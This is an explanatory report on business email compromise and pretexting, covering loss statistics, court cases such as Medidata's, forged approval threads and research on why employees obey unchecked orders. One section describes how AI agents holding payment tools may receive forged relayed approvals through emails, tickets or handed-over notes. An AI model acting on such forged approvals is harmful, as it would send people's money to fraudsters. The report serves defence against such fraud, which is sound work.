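# Business email compromise and pretexting as precedents for forged approvals relayed to AI agents

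## What these frauds are and what a relayed approval is

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a forged or hijacked business message tricks an organization into sending money or data. In a typical case, an employee in the accounts department receives an emailed payment request that appears to come from the chief executive or a regular supplier, believes it, and makes the transfer with their own login. The transfer looks to the bank like an ordinary instruction from a genuine customer.

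Business email compromise (BEC) no longer has to involve email. The current definition from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, also covers compromised phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

Pretexting is older and broader than BEC. It means using an invented identity and story to obtain information or action that the target would otherwise refuse. The story, or pretext, makes an odd request seem normal. BEC and pretexting overlap when the fraudster needs such a story, for example a secret acquisition, a supplier's change of bank or a tax audit. But either can occur without the other. Someone who phones a telecom company posing as a customer to get that customer's call records is pretexting without using any business message. In BEC, a criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can wait for a genuine invoice, change the account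 number and send it on, which takes hardly any story because the victim is expecting the invoice.

### From the telephone to the group chat

Histories trace the term "pretexting" to the FBI, which used it in 1974 for a technique its own investigators used. For decades, pretexting was done mainly by telephone. In the 1980s, attackers favored the operators who served deaf callers through teletypewriters, because those operators tended to be more patient than others. In 2006, it emerged that private investigators working for Hewlett-Packard had phoned telecom companies and posed as the people whose call records they wanted. The investigators were looking for the source of leaks to journalists.

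Criminals in Europe used the same method to steal company money. In "fake president" fraud (*fraude au président* in French), a caller poses as the head of the firm and asks an accountant for an urgent, confidential transfer.

American investigators first called the email form of this fraud the "Man-in-the-E-mail Scam." The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise* (2015) explains that the bureau began tracking it on October 1, 2013, and later renamed it to stress the business angle and avoid confusion with an unrelated scam. By December 1, 2014, the FBI had counted 2,126 victims and about $215 million in losses. The notice described three versions: a supplier's invoice with a new account number, a wire transfer order supposedly from an executive, and payment requests from an employee's hacked personal mailbox. The supplier request could also come by phone or fax. The FBI's later *Business E-mail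 Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, with figures to the end of 2016, added fraudsters posing as lawyers and the theft of employee data.

The chat version of this fraud needs no email. The Straits Times' *‘Do it now’* (2026) describes a Microsoft Teams group chat in which scammers posed as the chairman and the managing director of a Singapore healthcare firm. The scammers asked the chief financial officer for the firm's financial statements and then for a transfer of S$120,000. A compliance head at UOB, the firm's bank, told the newspaper that scammers also use voice and video, including AI imitations of executives.

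### The scale, and what complaint figures miss

The FBI and the Singapore police both publish counts of BEC.

| Source and period | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2023 | 21,489 | US$2.95 billion |
| FBI, 2024 | 21,442 | US$2.77 billion |
| FBI, 2025 | 24,768 | US$3.05 billion |
| Singapore police, first half of 2025 | 156 | S$19.5 million |
| Singapore police, first half of 2026 | 262 | S$57.3 million |

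Reported BEC losses in 2025 came to $3,046,598,558, or about $123,000 per complaint. BEC made up roughly 2.5% of complaints to the FBI that year and almost 15% of reported losses, second only to investment fraud. The figure of 21,442 complaints that some websites give for 2025 is the 2024 count.

The Singapore figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). BEC losses nearly tripled while total scam losses fell by 17.9%, but the rise starts from a low base. The force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* lists BEC among the scams whose losses dropped significantly that year. With only 262 cases, a few large transfers can also change the total substantially. In the same half-year, a single theft of about S$2.1 million drove the 71.3% rise in losses from social media impersonation scams.

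Singapore's totals also change after publication. In August 2025 the police put all scam losses for the first half of that year at S$456.4 million, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). The 2026 brief gives S$500.2 million for the same six months. The 2024 figure had been revised earlier, which The Star attributes to the reclassification of cases. The figures in the 2026 brief may well change too.

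The larger problem is unreported crime. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that the FBI's annual count relies entirely on submitted reports, and that an unknown number of victims never file one. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) gives some idea of the gap. Between October 2013 and December 2023, victims' complaints to IC3 added up to about $21.7 billion in "exposed" losses, which include both attempted and actual theft. Adding reports from law enforcement and filings by financial institutions raised the total to $55.5 billion. Complaints therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the losses the FBI could identify, and the larger total still omits losses that nobody reported.

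The FBI's category also covers fraud against private individuals, not only companies. In one case, an elderly home buyer in Missouri received wire instructions for over $1.3 million from what looked like the title company handling the purchase. People aged 60 and over filed 4,566 of the 2025 complaints, some of them on behalf of a business. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so a case that also fits another category may be counted there instead.

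The use of AI is even harder to count. Only 135 BEC complaints in 2025 mentioned it, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the BEC total. These figures are best read as minimums, because they include only complaints that refer to AI, and a victim fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned.

Neither country's totals show how many of these frauds involved one person telling another that somebody senior had approved the payment. Evidence of how much that step matters has to come from individual cases and from how the frauds work.

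### Principal, intermediary and executor

Suppose an accounts clerk receives a $40,000 invoice with a note from the director's assistant: "The director has approved this." The clerk pays it.

The director is the principal, the person entitled to give the approval. The assistant is an intermediary, who passes the approval on but is not entitled to give it. The clerk is the executor, who acts on it. The note is a relayed approval, a statement by someone other than the principal that the principal has approved an action.

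The note can be false in several ways. A criminal may have taken over the assistant's mailbox. An honest assistant may have been fooled by an email from someone posing as the director. Or there may be no criminal, and the assistant may have mistaken the director's "looks fine, I'll check it tonight" for approval. The clerk sees the same sentence in all of these cases as when the director really did approve, so the clerk can't tell from the wording whether the approval is real.

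### Which frauds depend on a relayed approval

Fraudsters who pose as lawyers depend on a relayed approval from the start. An outside lawyer normally has no power to approve a company's payments, so the employee has reason to follow the lawyer's instruction only if they believe an executive approved it. According to the FBI, these callers typically claim to be handling a confidential or time-sensitive matter and may press for speed or secrecy. They may also call at the end of the working day or week, when international banks are closing.

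A fraudster who impersonates an executive is posing as the principal, so the forged approval appears to come firsthand. Usually the fraudster writes to an employee who normally processes transfers. If that employee then asks a colleague to make the payment because "the CFO wants it today," the approval becomes a relayed one, and the colleague has only the employee's word for it. Sometimes the fraudster writes from the executive's account straight to the bank, so no one relays the approval. The theft of employee data works the same way, except that the request goes to human resources or bookkeeping and asks for tax forms.

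A fraudster posing as a supplier usually doesn't need a relayed approval, because the company often does owe the money and the right person may well have approved the payment. The fraudster instead forges the details of where to send it. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026) reports at least 66 cases of this kind, with losses of at least S$19 million, between January 1 and May 20, 2026. In some the scammers posed as the supplier, and in others as the victim's colleagues passing on the supplier's "new" bank details. Posing as a colleague is close to relaying an approval, since the message reports what the supplier supposedly wants.

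A criminal can use a hijacked mailbox for any of these frauds, but how they forge the approval depends on whose mailbox it is. They can send the approval directly from the director's account, or write "the director has approved this" from the assistant's account, a real address that the clerk has corresponded with for years.

### Three questions to keep apart

These frauds and the defenses against them are easier to follow if the reader separates three questions: who sent the message, who was entitled to approve the action, and what the payment system checks.

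Who sent a message is largely a technical question. The Singapore police advise firms to compare the sender's domain with the genuine one and to set up DMARC, an email standard that helps stop outsiders from forging a company's domain. These measures catch some crude forgeries, but DMARC on the company's own domain doesn't stop a criminal from using a lookalike domain with one letter changed, and neither measure helps when the criminal writes from the real account.

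Knowing for certain who sent a message may still leave open who was entitled to approve the request, and whether that person did. A clerk who could prove that the assistant wrote the note still wouldn't know whether the director had approved. Some standard advice, such as the Singapore Police Force's, is to verify an unusual request with the email's sender through a different medium, like a phone call. That works well against someone impersonating an executive, but with a relayed approval it leads back to the assistant, who may sincerely repeat the mistake. A callback, meaning confirmation with the principal or payee using contact details already on file, has to reach the director to confirm the approval.

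A banking portal may check the login, the size of the payment, or whether a second person has also approved the payment (dual authorization), but it will not check whether the director agreed unless someone has built that check in.

In the Teams case, the chief financial officer was wrong about who was writing to her, but she had good reason to think that a chairman and a managing director could give such an order. The firm did not transfer the money because it required a physically signed payment slip first, which the scammers could not provide over chat. She discovered the deception when she spoke to the real managing director. One of the firm's directors told The Straits Times that without the signature rule the S$120,000 would have been lost.

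The same questions arise for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as an email account or a payment interface. Its instructions often do not come directly from the person it works for. A user may approve a purchase in conversation with one agent, which then hands the payment to another with a note that the user has agreed. An agent may also read in an email or a support ticket that a manager has approved a request, or it may work from a summary of an earlier conversation. In these cases, the user or manager is the principal, whoever wrote the note or summary is the intermediary, and the agent holding the payment tool is the executor. Unless its developers have given it some other record to consult, that agent, like the clerk, has only a report of an approval.

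## How a forged approval passes through a finance department

In many companies, one employee enters a transfer and one or two colleagues have to approve it before the money leaves the account. Each of them needs a reason to believe that the payment is proper. The fraudster supplies part of that reason, and the employees supply the rest, often while following company procedures.

### What the fraudster supplies and what employees add

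To forge an order from an executive, a fraudster first needs to know who runs the company and who can make payments. It also helps to know how the executive writes. Some of this is public, and fraudsters get the rest by asking employees or breaking into mailboxes. LevelBlue's *BEC Email Trends* describes both methods. LevelBlue sells email filtering, and its figures come from messages it intercepted for customers in 2025. In some of these messages, fraudsters asked for an ageing report, which is a list of unpaid invoices, saying they needed it for an audit or a management review. The report shows which customers owe the company money. A fraudster inside a hijacked mailbox can also learn the company's payment schedule and copy the mailbox owner's writing style.

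Next, the fraudster needs a pretext. An acquisition works well because real ones involve large, sudden transfers, outside lawyers and strict confidentiality. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly found this pretext when it investigated email frauds against nine listed companies for a 2018 report. The companies lost a total of nearly $100 million, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC issues cyberfraud alert*. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the emails in the cases with a fake executive described foreign deals that had to close within days. Employees fill gaps in such a story with what they already know, so someone who has heard that the company is expanding may find an acquisition plausible without seeing proof.

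The same emails told recipients to keep the supposed deal secret from other employees. If a recipient complies, the colleagues who could expose the story never hear it. Many of the emails went to midlevel staff who had no part in the deal and so couldn't know that it didn't exist. LevelBlue also intercepted a sizeable number of scam emails aimed at new hires, who don't yet know how their managers write or what they normally ask for.

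In every fake-executive fraud that the SEC reviewed, the first email directed the employee to a supposed outside lawyer, who gave the instructions for the transfer. The fraudsters used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so a quick search would have turned up a real person. The email and the lawyer are the only evidence for each other, though to the employee the lawyer looks like a second source confirming the email.

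Fraudsters often wait for a reply before making their request. Microsoft, which sells email security, counted about 10.7 million BEC attacks in the first quarter of 2026. Each month, 82–84% of the opening emails were generic messages such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 9–10% asked outright for a payment or a document. A reply shows the fraudster that the employee is there and willing to talk, and it means the request comes in a conversation the employee has already joined.

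Finally, an employee has to turn the request into an instruction that the bank will carry out. The employee logs in with valid credentials, correctly completes the form with the account number and amount the fraudster provided, and collects whatever approvals the company requires.

### The Medidata transfer

Medidata Solutions, which provides cloud services to scientists who run clinical trials, lost $4,770,226 in September 2014 to someone posing as its president. It successfully sued its insurer for the loss. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described how the fraud worked in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2017).

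In the summer of 2014, Medidata told its finance department about its short-term plans, which included a possible acquisition, and instructed finance staff "to be prepared to assist with significant transactions on an urgent basis." This prepared them for the kind of request the fraudster later made. The court made no finding that the fraudster knew about the notice, and fake acquisitions are so common in these frauds that the match may have been a coincidence.

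On September 16, an accounts payable clerk who processed travel and entertainment expenses received an email that appeared to come from Medidata's president. The sender said that Medidata was close to finalizing an acquisition, that the matter was strictly confidential, and that a lawyer named Michael Meyer would contact her. The sender told her to give Meyer's demands her full attention, and she replied that she would make it a priority.

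A man calling himself Meyer phoned the same day. He wanted a wire transfer and said there was no time for a check. The clerk told him that she needed an email from the president requesting the transfer, and that a vice president and the director of revenue would have to approve it.

The conditions were sensible, but she had just explained them to the fraudster. The clerk and the two officers then received a group email, again apparently from the president, asking them to process and approve a payment on his behalf. "I already spoke with Alicia, she will file the wire," the fraudster wrote, referring to the clerk, and asked the other two to sign off. The message met both of the clerk's conditions by giving her a written request in the president's name and telling the officers to approve it.

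The sentence about having spoken with her also made the request harder for the officers to doubt, because it implied that a colleague already knew about the payment. If either had asked her, she could have confirmed in good faith that the president had written to her and that his lawyer had called.

The clerk logged on to Chase Bank's online system, entered the account details Meyer had given her and submitted the transfer. Both officers logged on and approved it. The Second Circuit noted that the money left that same day when it upheld the ruling in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company*.

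### How the president's picture got into a forged email

All three employees saw the president's email address and picture at the top of the forged messages. Medidata's own email system added the picture.

An email carries two sender addresses, which the parties in the case compared to the addresses on a posted letter. Mail servers use the one on the envelope to deliver the message, and the recipient normally sees only the one on the letter inside. The two don't have to match, so the fraudster could put the president's address on the letter even though the envelope carried the fraudster's real address.

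Medidata used Gmail for its company email. Gmail helped employees recognize their colleagues by comparing the sender's address on each incoming message with Medidata's employee profiles. If it found a match, it displayed that employee's full name, address and picture. The forged address matched the president's profile, so Gmail displayed his real details even though nobody had verified the address.

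The "Reply-To" address revealed the forgery, so the Second Circuit slightly overstated the resemblance when it wrote that the messages appeared "in all respects" to come from a high-ranking member of the company. This optional field tells the recipient's mail program where to send an answer. A fraudster who forges the sender's address normally needs it, because answers would otherwise go to the real executive.

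The DMARC standard exists partly to catch such mismatches, but it blocks the emails only where companies enforce it. Microsoft (2026) reports an increase since May 2025 in forged "internal" emails to companies that route incoming mail through another system before it reaches Microsoft's and that lack strict spoofing protections. In several of Microsoft's examples, the mail system delivered a message that had failed authentication checks, in one case to the spam folder, where a user could still open it.

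Many fraudsters don't go to this trouble. More than 70% of the sender addresses in LevelBlue's data belonged to free webmail services, where anyone can open an account and enter an executive's name as the sender. Others register a domain that resembles the company's. Nacha (2026), which governs the US network for direct bank payments, cites an Association for Financial Professionals survey in which 85% of organizations had received spoofed emails in 2025. More than half of respondents reported emails from domains that differed from a legitimate one by only a letter or two.

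### How Medidata's staff stopped the second transfer

On September 18, Meyer asked the clerk for another transfer. She entered it in the bank's system and the director of revenue approved it. But the vice president, who had approved the first payment two days earlier, thought the Reply-To address looked suspicious. He spoke to the clerk, and she wrote a new email to the president asking about the transfers. The president told them both that he hadn't requested any.

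She reached the president because she wrote a new email instead of replying. A reply would have gone to the fraudster, who would have confirmed the request. In this report's terms, she used an independent channel, a route to the principal that didn't come from the request. The same email would not have helped if the fraudster had taken over the president's mailbox instead of forging his address, because the fraudster could then have read her question and answered it.

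Medidata's procedure deserves only part of the credit for stopping the September 18 payment. It sent the payment to a second officer for approval, but he had approved one under the same procedure on September 16. On September 18 the director of revenue approved again, but the second officer looked at a part of the email that most people ignore and raised his doubt with a colleague whom the fraudster had told to keep quiet.

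### From a stranger's claim to an approved payment

Nobody at Medidata ever had good evidence that the president wanted the payment. But the payment looked better supported at each step, because it had the backing of a more trustworthy person or system than before.

| Who vouched for the payment | Who relied on it | What that person or bank had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster, as president and as lawyer | The clerk | A familiar name and picture, and a caller whom the email had announced |
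| The fraudster, citing the clerk | The two officers | The same name and picture, and a colleague's involvement |
| The clerk and the two officers | The bank | Valid logins, complete payment details and the required approvals |

The clerk had to decide whether to trust a man on the phone. The officers had a much easier decision, because they were approving a payment that an honest colleague was already handling. The bank had no reason to think about the president, because its customer's employees had entered and approved the payment under their own genuine logins.

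Much of the information that might have raised doubts was also lost along the way. The clerk knew that the account number came from a lawyer she had never dealt with, who was in too much of a hurry to wait for a check. A payment entry normally shows the account, the amount and the people who approved it, but not how the first of those people got the account number. The two approvals added little assurance, because both officers relied on the same forged email.

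When a bank questions a transfer, the answer it gets may come from the fraudster. In *Principle Solutions Group, LLC v. Ironshore Indemnity, Inc.* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit described a fraud against an American IT staffing company that took a little over two hours. At 9:10 a.m. on July 8, 2015, the company's controller received an email that appeared to come from a managing director. The sender wrote that he had been working in secret on a "key acquisition" and that she should deal only with a lawyer named Mark Leach. Five minutes later, "Leach" emailed her, posing as a partner at a London law firm. He sent details of a bank account in China and told her by phone that the managing director had approved the transfer.

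A colleague entered the payment and the controller approved it. Less than fifteen minutes later, Wells Fargo, the company's bank, put the payment on hold. The bank's fraud team sent the controller an email that advised customers to "verify your requestor." An attachment described the kind of fraud she was experiencing, in which fraudsters pose as executives and ask for large wires outside normal channels.

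She called Wells Fargo. By her account, the employee who answered asked her to verify with Leach how he had received the wire instructions. She asked Leach, who said the managing director had given them to him by phone. She passed this on, and the bank released the hold. At 11:21 a.m. more than $1.7 million left the account. The next day she spoke to the managing director, who hadn't been in the office when the email arrived.

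The bank stopped the right payment and sent the right warning, but its check failed because the question went to the lawyer, an intermediary whose only link to the managing director was his own word. The customer's controller then accurately reported the lawyer's false answer to the bank, which had good reason to trust her.

The judges disagreed about how suspicious she should have been. The majority pointed out that the scammers knew a great deal about the company's operations and staff, and that they had told her to deal only with Leach, which helped them get past the bank's check. The dissenting judge listed the people she could have called instead: the managing director, other managers, or the law firm on a different number. Any of these calls would have reached someone the scammers didn't control.

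### From email to text, chat and phone

Both frauds combined email with phone calls. Fraudsters now also try to move the conversation to the employee's mobile phone, often before they mention money. In LevelBlue's 2025 data, 43% of the lures were requests for contact, typically for a phone number. LevelBlue also counted about 5,000 unique "dual-channel" attacks, in which the fraudster uses two means of communication at once or in sequence. In 66% of these attacks the fraudster tried to switch to text messages, in 32% to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and in 2% to a personal email address.

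Attackers move the conversation from email to text because a company's security staff can filter its email but usually can't see its employees' private texts. Computer Weekly's *‘Dual-channel’ attacks are the new face of BEC in 2026* concludes that a successful switch makes email protection basically useless. Asking for the employee's number also makes the text less suspicious, because someone who has just given "the chief executive" their number expects a message from an unknown phone. The forged email at Medidata similarly prepared the clerk for Meyer's call.

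Two other techniques turn an employee's caution to the fraudster's advantage. In callback phishing, the message contains a phone number and urges the employee to call it. The employee places the call, which can feel like checking, but the person who answers works for the fraudster. LevelBlue recorded a 140% increase in spam campaigns of this type in 2025. (The word "callback" is unfortunate here, since the control of the same name requires a number from the company's own records.)

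The other technique, which LevelBlue calls contact details swapping, targets those records. A fraudster poses as another company's finance department and announces new official contact information. In some reported cases, the fraudster first phones the accounting department and then sends an email to confirm the change. If an employee saves the new details, anyone who later follows the rule and calls the number on file to verify an invoice will reach the fraudster.

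Most counts of these attacks come from companies that sell protection against them, and the counts don't agree well. Payroll requests made up 31% of the lures LevelBlue detected in 2025, according to Computer Weekly, but only 4.2% of the opening emails Microsoft detected in early 2026. The two companies serve different customers and sort messages into different categories, so neither figure represents BEC as a whole. Both figures also cover only what the companies' filters detected, which excludes anything said after a conversation moves to a private phone.

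*Fraud in the Cyber Era*, a survey by another vendor, Trustpair, covers more channels. In it, 62% of companies reported BEC, 45% text message scams and 44% impersonation by phone, but these figures don't show how often fraudsters combined the methods in a single attack.

### Fabricated approval threads

At Medidata, the fraudster had to pose as the president and the lawyer in turn, and wait for the clerk to respond. A fake email thread puts the whole exchange into one message. The employee receives what looks like a forwarded conversation in which a supplier asks for payment and an executive agrees, so paying seems to be the only step left.

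LevelBlue first saw fake email threads in 2022 and now calls them a common tactic, especially in invoice fraud. In one attempt to steal $47,000, the thread began with a supplier's notice of an overdue payment. The supplier's representative then appeared to escalate the matter to an executive, and the fraudster sent the fake exchange to the victim as a forwarded request to process the payment. According to Computer Weekly, the method came from state-backed hackers, who used invented participants against academics, diplomats and journalists for several years before financially motivated groups adopted it.

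A forwarded email thread is persuasive because it seems to show the approval taking place. But the earlier messages are only text in the body of the latest one, so anyone can type them. Mail systems check where the latest message came from, not whether the exchange quoted below it happened.

Microsoft published a detailed example in January 2026. A fraudster emailed a company's accounting department, using the department's own address as the sender and the chief executive's real name as the display name. The fraudster included an invented earlier exchange below the message, in which the chief executive appeared to copy in the accounting department so that it would pay invoices. The fraudster also asked the recipient to pay promptly to keep a discount, and not to reply.

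Most emails in this campaign came with three attachments. The first was an invoice, for $9,860 in the example Microsoft showed. The second was a US tax form with the name and social security number of the person supposedly owed the money, probably a victim of identity theft. The third was a letter, ostensibly from a bank employee, that repeated the account details on the invoice. A clerk who compared the documents would have found that they agreed, because the fraudster had prepared them together. The visible flaw was the sender's address, which was the same as the recipient's.

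More recent evidence is consistent with this but thinner. SecurityInfoWatch's *Trustmi Identifies Two Emerging Payment Fraud Threats in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports an analysis by Trustmi, a payment security vendor. Trustmi found a sharp increase in payment fraud attempts and singled out two techniques that rely on fabricated approvals and fake documentation. Trustmi calls these techniques emerging, although LevelBlue's account suggests that forged approval threads were already at least four years old.

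A fraudster who has hijacked a mailbox has little need to invent a story. They can find a real thread about a payment that is coming due, then reply from a lookalike address with new bank details. An employee who checks the earlier messages will find nothing wrong with them, because they are genuine.

Some fraudsters do not forge a message from the executive. LevelBlue saw cases in which they posed as IT staff and told employees that the chief executive had ordered sensitive documents transferred to a "secured" server. The employee has no email from the chief executive to examine and has to decide based only on the word of a supposed colleague.

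## Why employees act on an order they have not checked

Employees can usually check an executive's order with one phone call. Those who don't call may be deferring to rank, avoiding an awkward conversation, racing a deadline, keeping a secret or relying on a colleague. These causes often occur together, but a control that addresses one may have no effect on the others.

Deference to rank means treating a superior's order as reason enough to act. This is usually sensible, because executives do order payments, they often know things a clerk doesn't, and a company would get little done if its executives had to defend every order.

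Even employees who already suspect something may hesitate to question a superior. Asking a chief executive "did you really send this?" can sound like an accusation or an admission of incompetence. If the request is genuine, the employee has annoyed the boss and held up a deal. Employees can easily imagine that embarrassment, while fraud may seem unlikely.

Time pressure gives the employee a reason to pay first and check later. It also leaves less attention for details such as an odd reply address. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that multitasking and a heavy load on working memory severely impair people's ability to detect phishing messages, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving up information.

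Secrecy cuts the employee off from colleagues, who might know that the executive is on holiday or simply find the story strange.

Finally, an employee may believe that someone earlier in the chain has already checked the order. The two approving officers at Medidata may have believed this. The belief does not require fear of the boss, and it is stronger when the earlier colleague has a reputation for being careful. Of the five causes, this one is most closely tied to relayed approvals.

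### A telephone order on a hospital ward

In the best-known experiment on unchecked orders, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a man phoned 22 hospital nurses on duty, introduced himself as a doctor they had never met, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The order also broke hospital rules against taking medication orders by phone and giving drugs that weren't on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the pills, which were actually harmless, before an observer stopped them.

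According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the caller followed a script and the researchers had clear criteria for ending each call, so the nurses all faced much the same request. About half of those who obeyed had noticed that the dose was too high but trusted the doctor anyway, while the others never noticed. A more prominent warning on the label might have helped the nurses who missed the limit, but probably not those who saw it and went ahead.

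The researchers also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do. According to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, neither these nurses nor several of the investigators expected many nurses to comply. A finance director who asks staff whether they would make a payment on a fake chief executive's order may get equally unreliable answers.

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let the nurses talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses (11%) obeyed, according to revision notes on the study site Get Revising, compared with 95% in the original. With so few nurses, the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

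Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the opportunity to consult, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much each change mattered. Simply Psychology emphasizes knowledge of the drug, because a nurse who knew what an overdose of Valium would do could more easily justify defying the doctor by pointing to the harm to the patient. JoVE instead credits the chance to discuss the decision.

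Both explanations are relevant to payment fraud. An employee told to pay for a secret acquisition is unfamiliar with the deal and has no colleagues to consult, which puts them closer to the nurses in the 1966 experiment than to those in the 1977 one.

In a later survey, *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about the most recent time they had obeyed or defied a doctor's order they thought could harm a patient. According to JoVE, the nurses who refused had a greater sense of personal responsibility. The survey relied on memory, and nurses who refused may have described themselves as responsible because they had refused. Still, the finding fits the idea that people check less when they think the decision belongs to someone else.

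### Authority and urgency in phishing tests

Workplace phishing tests involve far more people than the hospital experiments. An employer sends its staff harmless fake phishing emails and records who clicks the link.

Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace*, analyzed nine phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. They rated each email for signs of authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click when the email contained authority cues. But there were only nine emails, and they could differ in many ways besides authority, so it is difficult to attribute the extra clicks to authority alone.

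Urgency may be even more effective. In *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, Raywood Burke draws that conclusion from earlier research but notes that researchers still need to compare the techniques properly.

Hydari and colleagues examined what happens after someone falls for a test email. Their study covered 19,341 staff at a large research university, who received 17 rounds of these emails between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the following one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't.

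Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, such as jobs or technical skills. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking once raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, even though everyone who clicked immediately saw a page of advice. In the model behind the higher figure, the increase was 11.1 points when the next email used the same persuasion cues and 4.1 points when it shared none of them. It was also larger after urgent emails and slightly smaller after emails that invoked authority. These results measure repeat clicks, so they don't show which cue fools more people in the first place. But they give a company reason to doubt that an employee who has fallen for one urgent request will be on guard against the next.

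How an employee reads a message depends on their job as well as the wording. Greene, Theofanos and Kostick (2018) examined four and a half years of phishing exercises in a unit of about 70 people at a US government research institution. Employees who clicked noticed different cues from those who didn't, and employees interpreted the same cues differently depending on their work. So an overdue invoice that would puzzle an engineer may look routine to an accounts clerk.

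### How much training helps

Companies often respond to these weaknesses with training. In the most common form, an employee who clicks on a test email sees a page that explains the mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this approach on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The center randomly assigned the employees to five groups, and each employee received one test email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked saw a different kind of training page in each of four groups, and only an error message in the control group.

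The click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%). The choice of email affected clicking far more than training did.

| Subject of the test email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, the four training groups |
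|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Docusign document | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training helped most, in relative terms, against the account login email, which few people fell for anyway. It made almost no difference against the most successful email, which was about vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

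One reason for the weak effect is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had started one without finishing. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is only because more careful people finish exercises, since employees who finished a plain page of advice did no better than those who left it. The center's separate annual security course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

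Ho and colleagues summarize other controlled trials, which are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training failed more phishing tests than those who received none. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain et al., 2024), a smaller trial, found that training helped slightly, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well, so the benefit may have come from the reminder that phishing exists.

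*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports much more positive results. In an organization with more than 1,300 employees, susceptibility to test emails fell by 52% within six to eight months of continuous training. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the fall could partly reflect easier emails. About 70% of the employees who fell for one email never fell for another, but this may not be due to the training, because many people who click once don't click again anyway. At UC San Diego Health, where a fifth of the employees received no training, about 54% of those who clicked once in eight tests never did so again.

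### From a click to a payment

None of these studies measured payments. The UC San Diego Health trial counted clicks. For some of their test emails, Hydari and colleagues also had data on whether staff entered their login details, which happened in 3% of cases. The emails differed between rounds, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 12.5% who clicked, but it suggests that many people stop before the more serious step.

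A payment takes even more steps. Employees click on links all day, and a click takes a second, but a large transfer requires entering account details and often involves a colleague, so the employee has more chances to notice a problem. The results of the vacation policy email therefore don't imply that 31% of finance staff would wire money to a stranger.

Other differences mean phishing tests could understate the danger. A test usually consists of a single email, while a BEC fraudster can choose an employee who handles payments, answer that person's questions and add a phone call from a fake lawyer. Much phishing training also teaches people to examine links, but a payment request may not contain any.

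The hospital experiments come closer to a payment in one respect, because the nurses did more than click: they began to carry out an order that could have harmed someone. However, the caller claimed to be a doctor, so the order seemed to come directly from a principal rather than through a fellow nurse.

An employee who receives an approval through a colleague could be more or less cautious than one who receives it directly from a superior. The employee may find it easier to question a colleague than a superior, but also has good reason to trust the colleague. Neither the nurse experiments nor the phishing trials included a colleague who passed on a false approval in good faith, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

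### Judgment or a fixed procedure

Even if employees are much better at spotting payment fraud than phishing emails, a company that depends on their judgment needs them to be right almost every time. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 50 fraudulent payment requests a year and its employees fall for 2% of them. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one loss in the year is about 64%. Training that cut the failure rate by a tenth, to 1.8%, would lower that chance only to about 60%, so a small improvement in judgment gives little protection against repeated attempts.

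Suspicion still helps because when a phishing email goes to thousands of people, one employee who reports it can protect the rest. This protection is weaker in BEC, where the fraudster may write to a single clerk and ask for secrecy. If that clerk isn't suspicious, there may be nobody else to raise the alarm.

The researchers in San Diego suggested that organizations focus on technical defenses. According to the trade publication HR Dive, they recommended two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and password managers that work only on the correct website. These measures protect passwords, but they would do little to stop an employee who has accepted a false approval and makes the payment with their own login.

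A procedure that applies to every large or unusual payment addresses the causes of compliance more directly. Employees don't have to feel suspicious before they check, and the check is less insulting because they can say the rule applies to everyone. In Rank and Jacobson's experiment, knowing about the drug may have given nurses a reason to refuse that they could defend to a doctor. A payment rule can give a clerk a similar reason, even if the clerk knows nothing about the supposed deal.

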